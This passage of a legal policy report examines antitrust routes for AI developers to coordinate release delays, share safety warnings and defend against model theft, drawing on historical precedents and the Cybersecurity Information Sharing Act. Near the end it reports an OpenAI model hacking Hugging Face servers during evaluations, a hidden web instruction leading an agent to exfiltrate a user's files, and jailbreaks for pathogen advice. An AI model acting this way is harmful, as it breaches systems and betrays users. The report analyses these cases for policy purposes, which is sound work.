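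The number of participants might be a problem. Section 708 requires them to be "reasonably representative" of their industry or of a segment of it, so the secretary would have to explain why Meta and SpaceX were missing. Inviting every frontier developer would solve this and improve safety, but customers would then have fewer alternatives during a delay, and the attorney general would have more reason to worry about competition.

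The attorney general's finding would probably be the hardest step. The attorney general would have to conclude that it wouldn't be enough for the developers to share test results without promising to wait, to wait 30 days instead of 90, or to send separate letters to the government. The developers would reply that competition prevents any of them from waiting alone. Section 708 requires the attorney general to consider whether the country's defense requires a restraint on competition, whereas in *Professional Engineers* the Supreme Court refused to consider an argument that competition was dangerous. This may be the section's main attraction for companies that want a coordinated delay. An attorney general who accepted the developers' argument would probably still insist that each developer be free to release its model as soon as it had fixed the problem.

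The developers could put their general aim in the agreement, and put the test, the failing score and the 90 days in a plan of action. They could then replace an outdated test without reopening the agreement. But the new plan would need another certification and another finding by the attorney general, which would be slower than amending a private contract.

Reporting a failure would be fairly simple if the Commerce Department copied the nuclear rules. Under those rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025), a company can meet the department alone to hand over information, as long as the attorney general and the FTC promptly receive a copy. A developer could report a failed test this way without telling its competitors about an unreleased model.

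The nuclear rules would be much less helpful in making the delay binding. They let any company leave the agreement by giving written notice, and they void any term that conflicts with the rules. Under the same rules, the three developers would have a defense against antitrust suits but not the firm commitment they wanted from a contract.

Even with rules already in place, FEMA needed almost five months to go from the president's delegation to an agreement, so AI developers might well have new models ready for release before their first agreement took effect.

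### Can a law about production support a delay?

The main legal objection is that the Defense Production Act is for producing things. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, made a version of this argument against President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the Act to make AI developers report on their training and testing. Mehra argued that the Act's text and history are about securing tangible goods in a crisis, and that Biden had stretched it to cover speculative dangers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An agreement to withhold a model fits Mehra's reading even less, because a reporting rule at least leaves companies free to sell their products.

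Before 2009, this objection might have been decisive. Section 708 then allowed agreements that would help defend the country "through the development of preparedness programs and the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Congress deleted those words, and an agreement now only has to "help provide for the national defense". Courts usually assume that Congress deletes words for a reason. The section's heading still mentions expanding supply, and the Energy Department repeated much of the old wording in its nuclear rules, but a heading or an agency's rules can't restore a limit that Congress removed.

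The Act's definition of national defense is also wide. According to the Congressional Research Service, it includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, along with military and energy production. The Act counts preventing terrorist attacks within the United States as homeland security, which seems to cover keeping people from building biological weapons. Mehra notes that emergency preparedness covers disasters that people cause, and accepts that manufacturers can use voluntary agreements to plan for crises that have not yet happened.

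Presidents have read the Act's definition of national defense broadly. The Biden administration used the Act to speed up deliveries of baby formula. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that in October 2026 President Trump declared shortfalls in energy production a national defense risk. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". These examples give the developers only limited support, because both presidents were using other parts of the Act to increase the supply of a product. They expanded the list of products that matter to national defense, whereas the developers would need a court to accept a new way of serving it.

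The developers would do best to present the delay as part of a preparedness program. The 90 days would give the company time to repair its model and the government time to warn laboratories that sell synthetic DNA about what the model had revealed. A judge who followed the Act's current text would probably accept this argument, but one who gave more weight to its original purpose might not. The developers would have the burden of proof.

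Companies that joined a voluntary agreement would also bear the risk that the president had misread the statute. Section 707 protects companies that comply with an order under the Act even if a court later declares the order invalid. Section 708 has no similar provision for companies that join a voluntary agreement, and its defense applies only to agreements that officials approved "in accordance with this section". A plaintiff could argue that no official had the power to approve a delay, so the approval was invalid.

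Congress might make the argument slightly easier. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense and set up a subcommittee on emerging technologies, including AI. As of August, the bill had no Senate counterpart. If passed, it would only strengthen the already fairly strong link between biological weapons and national defense, and would not resolve the dispute over withholding products.

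### Sharing warnings and protecting models from theft

Section 708 fits some other safety agreements better, because nobody has to withhold a product.

| | 90-day delay | Sharing warnings | Joint defense against theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to national defense | Preventing biological attacks | Strong for biological and cyber threats, weak for most other problems | Keeping foreign governments from taking models with military uses |
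| What the attorney general might object to | A milder agreement could be enough | Companies could send warnings to the government instead | Common rules could shut out small developers |
| Effect on customers | They wait for the model | Little or none | Little, unless companies jointly refuse to serve someone |
| Need for the defense | High | Low, except for news about unreleased models | Moderate |

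FEMA's agreement is a useful precedent for sharing information. Frontier developers could use a similar agreement to warn each other about new ways of getting biological or hacking advice out of a model. Most such warnings already carry fairly little legal risk under Section 1, and few companies would accept public notices and transcripts for a little more legal protection. The procedure would be worth the trouble for warnings that reveal details of an unreleased model. Officials could hear the details first and decide how much the other companies needed to know.

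Joint defense against theft would probably be the easiest agreement to justify. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, it gets the model without paying to train it. Developers could share signs of an attack, agree on security standards and test each other's defenses. Some of this is lawful without section 708, but an agreement to cut off any customer who seemed to be stealing from one of them would be a joint refusal to deal, like the one in *Silver*, and an innocent customer might sue. An approved plan of action could specify the evidence developers needed and give the customer a chance to respond, and developers who followed the plan would have a defense.

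The developers should be careful about calling their models critical infrastructure. Mehra quotes the Act's definition, which covers physical or "cyber-based" systems so vital that their "degradation or destruction" would be debilitating. Theft may not fit this definition, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original working. Homeland security would be a safer basis, as would the connection to military production if the Pentagon uses the model. The government's past use of section 708 would also help. When the Department of Energy explained why the country needed nuclear fuel, it listed the "global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" among the challenges to national security. An administration that wants to win this race has an obvious reason to protect American models from theft, but less reason to delay their release.

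### Presidents and foreign regulators

President Trump has rejected a slowdown, so he is unlikely to start the process for a coordinated delay, and developers cannot start it themselves. A later president could start it without waiting for Congress. The Commerce Department could prepare by deciding whether FEMA's rules suit AI and by training people to supervise an agreement. Relying on executive action also makes the protection fragile, because a new attorney general could end an approved agreement at any time.

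Foreign law is a bigger problem for AI companies than it was for the makers of medical supplies or nuclear fuel. The government used agreements in those industries mainly to supply the United States, whereas frontier developers sell the same models around the world. The section 708 defense applies only to American antitrust law. Companies facing a foreign regulator sometimes argue that their own government forced them to act, but developers could hardly say this about an agreement that American law calls voluntary. The attorney general's published finding might hurt them in Europe, because it would show that American officials had expected the agreement to restrict competition. Section 708 lets any interested person submit written views on a draft, so the commerce secretary could at least invite the European Commission to raise objections before the developers signed.

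## What happened when governments supervised cooperation between rivals before?

The government has used section 708 too rarely for anyone to learn much from the results. It supervised cooperation between competitors on a far larger scale during the Depression and the two world wars, and it made a special arrangement for oil companies after the 1973 embargo. Some of this cooperation ended when the emergency did, but some turned into cartels that the Justice Department was still prosecuting years later.

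### The War Industries Board

In July 1917, three months after the United States entered the First World War, the Council of National Defense set up the War Industries Board to organize production. The Board set priorities for factories and arranged price-fixing agreements for raw materials, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street financier, took charge in March 1918.

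Baruch's staff could not run every industry from Washington, so they worked through trade associations, and hundreds of trades formed a national association for the first time. *Report on Antitrust Implications of Joint Industry Activities under Price Controls* (Sadd, Huth and colleagues, 1975) quotes Baruch's later account of the "tremendous advantage" that businessmen had found in "common action with their natural competitors". Many of the supervisors were businessmen on leave from the industries they oversaw.

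Congress gave the companies no antitrust exemption, and the attorney general, Thomas Watt Gregory, declined to find one in another wartime law, the Food Control Act of 1917. In *Thomas Watt Gregory to Herbert Hoover*, he advised that the act let the president make voluntary arrangements but gave him "no power" to authorize price-fixing among producers. Companies that worked with the Board had to rely on the government to hold back from enforcing the antitrust laws against them. The Justice Department did hold back, and it asked the Supreme Court to postpone its case against U.S. Steel until after the war.

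The Board persuaded manufacturers to make fewer varieties of many products, which saved materials and labor. It also got carmakers to cut their output sharply in 1918 by threatening to withhold their steel and coal. It is hard to say how much the Board added to war production, because the government was also spending enormous sums on weapons. The Board's price agreements were expensive because they usually set prices high enough to keep inefficient producers in business, which gave efficient producers very large profits.

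The Board closed at the end of 1918, but many of the trade associations continued, and the Justice Department took several to court. In *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), the Supreme Court ruled that hardwood producers had broken the law by exchanging detailed reports on their prices, stocks and production plans. The Court relaxed its position in two 1925 cases. As Sadd and colleagues summarize them, an association could share business data if the data described only past transactions, did not identify individual companies and were also available to customers. A warning about an unreleased AI model would fail all three conditions, although it would contain no prices.

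### The codes of 1933

Kirat and Marty describe how supporters of planning defended the War Industries Board's coordination between government and large companies as a model for peacetime. They got a chance to try this model with the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933. Hugh Johnson, who had represented the Army on the Board, ran the new National Recovery Administration.

The oil code in *Socony-Vacuum* was one of more than 500 that officials approved under the Act in less than two years. Trade associations drafted the codes, and industries without an association formed a group to do so. Approval exempted a code from antitrust law and made violating it a crime. Officials had far too many codes to examine closely, and they left much of the daily administration to industry committees. Codes set minimum prices, limited production and made companies disclose their prices to each other.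 In return, employers had to accept minimum wages, maximum hours and the right of workers to bargain collectively.

The Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act's system of industry codes in *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935), weeks before the Act was due to expire. The government had prosecuted the Schechter brothers, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, for violating New York's live poultry code. The Court unanimously held that Congress could not delegate its lawmaking power with so few limits, and that the brothers' local sales were also beyond federal control. The first objection applies less to a voluntary agreement that binds only the companies that sign it than to a law that lets the largest AI developers write binding rules for everyone else, which would be much closer to the poultry code.

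### Did the codes delay recovery?

Economists still disagree about how much harm the codes did. In *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, Cole and Ohanian (2004) noted that the recovery was very weak and that real wages in several sectors rose well above trend. In 1939, output per adult was still 27 percent below its long-run trend. They built a mathematical model of the economy in which companies could collude only if they also paid high wages, and compared it with one in which companies and workers competed. They attributed about 60 percent of the shortfall in output to the New Deal's labor and cartel policies.

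The codes lasted less than two years, so this estimate depends on what happened afterward. Cole and Ohanian argue that the cartels survived because the government seldom enforced antitrust law in the late 1930s, and that a 1935 labor law kept wages high. Their figure therefore measures the combined effect of several policies, and an antitrust exemption alone might have done much less damage. *Behavior of the Labor Market* (2012) reviews similar arguments about wages. Vedder and Gallaway tied persistent unemployment to New Deal wage policies, and Powell argued that expensive labor led companies to replace workers with machines.

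Gauti Eggertsson used a different model and concluded instead that the codes helped. Prices had been falling and interest rates were close to zero, so people expected debts to become harder to repay. A policy that made them expect higher prices encouraged them to borrow and spend. He also pointed to the 39 percent growth in output from 1933 to 1937. That growth is compatible with the weak recovery Cole and Ohanian describe, because an economy can grow quickly from a very low point and still be far below trend.

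The argument became political after the 2008 election, when some people hoped President Obama would respond to the financial crisis with a new New Deal. The Levy Economics Institute published a brief examining Cole and Ohanian's case against the original one. Even if Eggertsson's defense of the codes is right, it is of little use for an AI safety agreement, because it depends on deflation and near-zero interest rates and treats higher prices as the benefit.

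Evidence from single industries avoids some of these problems. Mark Chicu, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth studied cement plants, which compete mainly with their neighbors because cement is expensive to move. Before the codes, a plant charged less when its nearest neighbor had lower costs, as one would expect of competitors, but this relationship disappeared under the codes. The study shows more directly than the national models that an exemption could stop companies from competing, though it doesn't measure the effect on the whole economy.

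Many companies broke the codes despite their legal backing. Jason Taylor and Peter Klein found that compliance collapsed in the spring of 1934, once companies saw that the government would rarely punish violations. But some industries kept cooperating after the legal protection ended in 1935. Sadd and colleagues report that the Justice Department brought 72 criminal and 58 civil cases against trade associations and their members between 1939 and 1943. Companies settled nearly all of them without a trial.

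### The wartime certificates

The government was more careful in the Second World War. In the spring of 1941, officials preparing for war wanted companies to form industry committees, but many executives feared Thurman Arnold, the head of the Antitrust Division. On 29 April, Attorney General Robert Jackson sent two defense agencies a letter that set out what companies could safely do.

Hamilton's *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency* reproduces Jackson's terms. An industry committee could gather information and make recommendations, but it could not set policy for the industry or pressure anyone to comply. Only the government could ask a company to act. The Justice Department had to clear the general plan, and the agency's lawyers had to approve each specific request in writing. The department promised not to prosecute companies that followed such a request in good faith,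 but kept the right to seek an injunction against any practice that proved harmful.

Officials used this procedure for limits on output as well as new production. Hamilton lists plans to make fewer cars, cut back on certain types of sheet and strip steel, and use less tin and cork. Other plans let aircraft makers license each other's patents and helped washing machine manufacturers convert to war work. Hamilton ran the Antitrust Division's National Defense Section, so his praise for the procedure is not independent. The letter did not bar private lawsuits.

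In a law about small business, the U.S. Congress (1942) filled that gap. Section 12 worked as follows:

1. The chairman of the War Production Board, a federal agency, asked companies in writing to do something or approved their plan in writing.
2. He consulted the attorney general and certified that the conduct was "requisite to the prosecution of the war".
3. Nobody could then bring a prosecution or civil action over that conduct under the federal antitrust laws.
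4. The attorney general published the certificate and reported to Congress at least every 120 days.
5. The chairman could withdraw a certificate at any time, but companies stayed protected for what they had already done.

A certificate barred the lawsuit, while section 708 now gives companies only a defense that they must prove. Unlike section 708, however, a certificate did not cover state antitrust law. Section 12 also expressly applied to "the omission to do any act or thing", so Congress has given federal officials the power to protect an agreement not to do something, at least during a war.

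A separate arrangement dealt with antitrust cases that might interfere with war production. From March 1942, the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy could have an investigation or lawsuit postponed, although the attorney general could appeal to the president. Postponed cases would resume when they no longer threatened production, and officials asked Congress to extend the deadlines for bringing them.

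Penicillin is probably the best example of what wartime cooperation achieved. More than twenty drug companies exchanged technical information, which *Alexander Fleming* credits with rapidly accelerating manufacture before the D-Day landings of June 1944. The companies and the government also paid for a large effort to make penicillin chemically, but it produced no practical method during the war. Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, notes a disagreement over when the companies were free of antitrust risk on that project. An FTC history dates this to 7 December 1943, when the chairman of the War Production Board signed a plan for collaboration. Other historians say the companies were not fully protected until June 1944, but that antitrust law never really threatened the work.

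Rubber companies pooled patents and research to replace supplies that Japan had cut off, and American output of general-purpose synthetic rubber grew from 231 tons in 1941 to about 70,000 tons a month in 1945. But such arrangements favored companies that were already large. Just before the war, 56 corporations held about three-quarters of the value of military supply contracts.

Most of this protection ended soon after the war. Congress repealed section 12 in July 1947 and let the remaining certificates run for up to six more months (note in the U.S. Code, 2011). In a law on the rubber industry, the U.S. Congress (1948) then adopted a policy of ending the wartime patent pooling. Sadd and colleagues count about 652 industry advisory committees during the war, but they found no wave of antitrust cases that clearly grew out of wartime controls. There had been such waves of cases after 1918 and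 1935.

### The oil companies and the International Energy Agency

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the United States and other importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and promised to share oil in a severe shortage. If the group's supply fell by 7 percent, the agency could direct oil to the members that needed it most. The oil companies owned the tankers and knew where the cargoes were, so the plan required them to share confidential data and reroute shipments together.

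Congress gave oil companies an antitrust defense in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975, but only for cooperation under the International Energy Agency (IEA) program. The companies had to follow rules that the attorney general approved, and the FTC and the Justice Department helped develop and monitor their agreement. A full-time federal employee had to call and chair their meetings, except those of the IEA's own bodies, which an American official could hardly control. The Act's procedures were the "sole procedures" for getting the defense, according to OpenJurist's *Part B*. According to a summary of a related bill in the Ford Library, the Act would rule out any new international oil agreements outside the program.

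The companies also needed protection abroad, and in 1983 the European Commission exempted them from European competition law for ten years. AI developers would need a similar exemption, but the oil companies could get theirs because European governments had helped design the program and wanted it to work.

What the companies' cooperation achieved is less clear. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, concluded that without the IEA, the United States would have to compete with its allies for scarce oil. It also found that IEA members had built a framework but had not yet done much to reduce their vulnerability. The IEA did not order any oil sharing in its first four decades. Its members relied more on coordinated releases from their reserves, which they first made in 1991. A law passed in 1998 changed the antitrust defense, and the Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action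 to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) announced matching changes to the companies' agreement. The main burden has been administrative, since officials have to monitor companies that are mostly preparing for a shortage.

The legal protection has lasted longer than the crisis that led to it. PolicyRisk's *International Voluntary Agreements* shows that the section was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026. The exemption covers only oil companies' response to an international emergency, so it has not become a general license for them to cooperate.

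### Nuclear operators without an exemption

The nuclear industry built a lasting system of safety cooperation without an antitrust exemption. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities realized that an accident at one plant could close every plant. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company operating a commercial reactor joined.

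INPO sends teams of experts to inspect each plant about every two years. They give the plant a grade and discuss it confidentially with the company's chief executive, who also has to face the other chief executives at an annual meeting. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and passes the lessons to all its members. Its members do not set electricity prices or agree to generate less power.

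Congress ruled out implied immunity by putting an antitrust saving clause in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. INPO had little need for protection, partly because most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies with regulated prices and did not compete. An agreement to share safety lessons therefore posed little threat to competition.

INPO also depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) power to shut down plants, which INPO itself lacks. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. It wrote a damning report while the plant was closed, and the utility's top executives soon left. The threat of an NRC shutdown gives executives a reason to take INPO's private criticism seriously.

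Insurers add a financial incentive. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Another federal law can require every reactor operator to contribute more than $150 million per reactor if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Each company therefore has a direct stake in how well the others run their plants.

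Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so the drop cannot be credited to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations alone.

### Why some cooperation turned into cartels

| Case | Who decided what companies would do | Antitrust protection | What happened in the end |
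|---|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board | Officials and trade associations together | None from Congress | The Board closed in 1918, but some associations kept cooperating |
| Codes of 1933 | Industries drafted the rules and the government approved them | Exemption for conduct under an approved code | Struck down in 1935, but some industries kept cooperating |
| Wartime certificates | Officials, in written requests or approvals | Bar on federal antitrust suits | Repealed in 1947 |
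| Oil companies' agreement | Governments and companies, for one kind of emergency | Antitrust defense | Still in the U.S. Code in 2026 |
| INPO | The members, under a strong regulator | None | Still operating |

The clearest difference is that the codes let a trade association write the rules for how its members competed, whereas a certificate covered a specific act that an official had requested. A company that had learned to match its rivals' prices had a strong reason to keep doing so, while one that had stopped making cars to save steel had no reason to stay out of car production after the war.

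Cooperation could continue after the supervision ended. The War Industries Board closed within weeks of the armistice, but its trade associations still had staff, members and a habit of exchanging information. Sadd and colleagues also take this as a warning to companies, because the government that encourages cooperation in a crisis "will not hesitate to attack" any that continues afterward.

Who supervises also matters. Hamilton quotes a 1940 article in *The Economist* that blamed Britain's slow rearmament partly on officials drawn from "organized industry", who left existing producers undisturbed. Written safeguards are not enough either. During the Korean War, the Justice Department said that government officials had to call and chair industry advisory committee meetings, and that the committees could only advise. Abrams (1952), in *Antitrust Laws in National Emergency*, reports that within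 five months the department was complaining that committees had met without a government chairman and that many had made decisions themselves. By September 1951 it had a list of eighteen improper practices.

Five cases are too few to prove which safeguard made the difference. The Second World War also differed from the Depression in ways unrelated to antitrust procedure. Wartime factories had more orders than they could fill, so they did not need a cartel to keep prices up.

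### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The wartime penicillin program and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) are encouraging precedents for sharing safety information. Drug companies exchanged valuable technical knowledge without forming a lasting cartel, and nuclear operators have reported their mistakes to each other for decades. But AI developers compete much more directly than utilities did when INPO was founded in 1979, so they would have to be more careful about what their reports revealed. They also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a dangerous plant if its operator ignores its peers.

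A coordinated delay is harder to compare with this past cooperation, because most of it was meant to increase production or move supplies to where they were most needed. Even the cuts in car production freed steel for tanks. The 90-day agreement would hold back a model to prevent harm from the model itself. Developers could use the time and computing power for safety research, but the agreement would not require it.

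The 90-day agreement is closest in form to the codes that limited production, which have the worst record of the five. But the codes restricted ordinary output to raise prices, while the three developers would delay only a model that had failed a test. The IEA's 7 percent threshold is a better precedent for this kind of trigger, since oil companies could not invoke the emergency plan whenever it suited them. Governments can measure an oil shortage fairly objectively, though, whereas the developers would have written the test and set the failing score themselves.

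Supervisors would also find it harder to judge whether a delay was worth continuing. Wartime officials could count penicillin doses and tons of rubber. If nobody uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, officials will not know whether the delay prevented an attack or whether nobody was planning one. The companies could go on claiming success for years, and the government would have no clear point at which to stop, such as the end of a war.

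The companies would also have weaker incentives to cooperate. When carmakers stopped civilian production in 1942, the government replaced much of the lost business with military contracts, and no American rival could take their customers. An AI developer that waited 90 days would get no such compensation, and a competitor outside the agreement could sell to its customers in the meantime. Companies faced the same temptation under the codes of 1933 and broke them, even though doing so was a crime.

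## How does the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information work?

Congress has passed an antitrust exemption that covers some of what AI developers want to tell each other. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets competitors exchange technical information about attacks on computer systems, and help each other respond, without asking an official first. Hackers often use the same method against many companies, so a warning from the first victim can protect the rest. But in 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to share because lawyers had advised them that "sharing of information among competitors may raise antitrust concerns" (quoted in Just Security).

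### The policy statement of 2014

The two agencies tried to remove this fear with a joint policy statement on 10 April 2014. They wrote that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock" for companies with legitimate reasons to exchange such information. According to the Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*, they reasoned that threat information is usually technical and limited in scope, unlike prices, output or business plans. For example, a bank that learns which internet addresses an attacker used can block them without learning what a rival will charge for a mortgage.

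The Antitrust Division had taken the same view in 2000, when the Electric Power Research Institute proposed a program to exchange real-time information about attacks. Next TV's *DOJ* reports that the Division said it did not intend to take enforcement action. In 2014 the agencies still expected companies to limit exchanges of competitively sensitive information, as Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014) advised clients.

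Like other enforcement guidance, the statement could not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that the statement offered no liability protection or safe harbor, and getting such protection was a main reason companies had supported legislation.

### What the 2015 Act protects

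Congress passed the Act 20 months later. Its main provisions, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, let a private company share certain information with any other private company or with the government. Nobody has to approve or attend the exchange, so the Act is much quicker to use than section 708. Congress excluded foreign powers but not foreign companies in general, so a private French developer such as Mistral could take part.

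The Act depends on four terms, which now appear in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024):

- A **cybersecurity threat** is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. An action that only breaks a consumer service's terms does not count.
- A **cyber threat indicator** is information needed to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm from an incident, including what the intruder took. The list ends with "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", unless another law prohibits its disclosure.
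- A **defensive measure** is something applied to an information system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability. It cannot be something that breaks into or seriously damages another organization's system without consent.
- A **cybersecurity purpose** is the purpose of protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability. Congress did not require this to be a company's only purpose.

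Suppose a cloud company discovers that intruders are exploiting a flaw in its login software. It can tell a competitor about the flaw, the addresses the intruders used and the filter that stopped them. It must first remove any personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, and both companies must protect what they exchange from unauthorized access. The competitor must respect any lawful limits the first company puts on how the information is used. If the competitor has trouble with the filter, the first company can send engineers to help, because the antitrust exemption covers "assistance" with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat.

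Conduct within these limits "shall not be considered a violation" of the antitrust laws. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must also promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a company for sharing an indicator or defensive measure in accordance with the Act. This is valuable to a general counsel who fears years of litigation more than losing. But Congress did not mention assistance in that provision, so a company that assisted another by lending engineers might spend longer in court before its exemption ended the case.

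The exemption covers state antitrust laws only to the extent they are consistent with federal law, so a plaintiff could argue that the exemption does not cover a stricter state law. This argument would probably fail, because the U.S. Code section *Construction and preemption* overrides state laws that restrict an activity the Act authorizes.

The same provisions do not protect price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization or boycotts. They also do not protect exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". Companies must defend such exchanges under ordinary antitrust law, which does not make them automatically illegal. The exclusion of future competitive planning is a particular problem for AI developers, since a rival's release date is an obvious example.

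A company can use the exemption without telling the government anything. If it shares an indicator with a federal agency, the Act exempts the indicator from public disclosure and bars officials from using it to regulate the company's lawful activities, although they can use it to inform general cybersecurity rules. Inspectors general must report every two years on how the executive branch carries out the Act. But the Act does not make any official responsible for checking whether companies abuse the antitrust exemption, so the main safeguard is a lawsuit by someone who discovers the abuse.

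### Did companies share more?

The Act's effect is hard to measure because companies do not have to report what they share with each other. Most of the evidence concerns Automated Indicator Sharing, a federal program that passes threat data between computers in real time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the program mainly distributes indicators from government agencies, though companies can contribute their own. One of the main worries in 2015 was that personal information would be shared in violation of the Act, but the same report notes that recent inspector general reviews have not found this.

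In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the program had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. One important reason was that a federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns. The antitrust exemption was in force throughout, so fear of antitrust liability is unlikely to explain the decline. But these figures exclude what companies share directly with each other, where the exemption matters most.

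According to Just Security, the Act may have changed little about what antitrust law permitted, but it made the law much clearer. This is plausible, since the agencies had already said in 2014 that ordinary threat sharing was unlikely to break the law. The Act is therefore a better precedent for protecting low-risk conversations between AI developers than for protecting agreements that courts might condemn.

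Companies still have some fear of liability despite clarity about antitrust. In November 2026, GAO reported experts' concern that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). GAO's sixteen policy options included long-term liability protection.

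### Two lapses and another deadline

The Act was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not extend it in time. Its protections lapsed from 1 October until 12 November, when the law that ended a long government shutdown restored them. They lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then extended the Act to 30 September and later, in a stopgap funding law, to 11 December 2026. Most of the Defense Production Act also expires that day.

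These lapses are a rough test of how much companies rely on the Act. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or sharing more. He also said the government was sending fewer alerts because it had less staff and money for cybersecurity, which an antitrust exemption cannot fix.

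The test has limits, because the longer lapse lasted only six weeks and companies had reason to expect Congress to renew the Act. Established groups may also have kept sharing out of habit. An AI developer starting a new arrangement with its rivals would be more like the newcomers Daniel worried about.

It is not entirely clear whether the Act now protects what companies shared during the lapses. Guidance from the federal cybersecurity agency lists both gaps, but *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February renewal as retroactive to September 2025. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that Congress replaced the old expiry date with a new one. On a literal reading, the Act has therefore been in force without a break since 2015. A company that shared a warning in October 2025 could make that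 argument in court, but its lawyers could not have counted on it at the time.

By late November 2026 Congress had not agreed on a longer renewal. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House provision, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, is blocking a long-term extension. He wants Congress also to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, but does not particularly object to the antitrust exemption.

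If the Act expires again, companies will keep its protection for anything they shared while it was in force, but not for new warnings. An unrelated dispute could likewise hold up the renewal of an AI exemption with an expiry date.

### How far does the Act reach AI?

Congress wrote the Act before generative AI, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not specifically address AI. The Act's definitions are still broad enough to cover some AI risks, because a model runs on an information system and its weights are information stored there. The main limit is that the Act is meant to protect computer systems and their data from attack, while many of the risks that worry AI developers involve what a model could do to people.

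**Stolen model weights** fit the exemption most clearly, because an intruder who copies them harms the confidentiality of information on the developer's system. The developer can tell competitors how the intruder got in and what was taken, and they can help investigate. Developers therefore don't need the president's approval for much of the joint defense against theft that they might pursue under section 708. But the Act would not protect an agreement among developers to stop serving a customer they suspected, since that agreement could be a boycott.

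**A software vulnerability found by a model** also clearly qualifies. The Act covers any feature of hardware or software that could help someone defeat a security control, whether a person or a model found it. A developer can share the flaw and a proposed repair with competitors who use the same software. The developer has much weaker protection if it adds that the model that found the flaw is unreleased and will go on sale in March, because competitors don't need the release date to repair their systems.

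The Act can also apply when an AI model is the attacker. Just Security mentions an incident in which an OpenAI model, during evaluations, hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Developers could share the techniques a model had used in such a break-in. They could also argue that research into why the model attacked describes an "attribute" of the threat. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between labs, but thinks an express exemption would be more prudent.

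Tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards are harder to classify. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger, that is an ordinary security threat. But a user who persuades a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen hasn't stolen data or damaged the system. The developer could argue that the user defeated a security control, but the Act defines a security control as protection for a system and its information, so a court might not accept that argument.

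The most contested case is distillation, in which a company sends a model a very large number of queries and trains its own model on the answers to give it similar abilities. Just Security describes Chinese labs doing this to American models by deceptive means. The best defense may require cooperation, since each developer sees only the queries sent to its own model. Useful evidence includes account details, network origins, patterns of behavior and coded versions of the prompts.

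A developer could argue that distillation is an unauthorized effort to extract confidential information, namely the abilities the developer spent heavily to create. Its case would be stronger if the lab had used stolen accounts or evaded a block on its country. But a distiller receives only answers, which the developer intended its customers to see, and the model keeps working normally. The exclusion for consumer terms is another obstacle if the distiller only broke the rules of a consumer subscription. The exclusion does not cover business contracts, but the developer would still have to show that the queries threatened its system or information.

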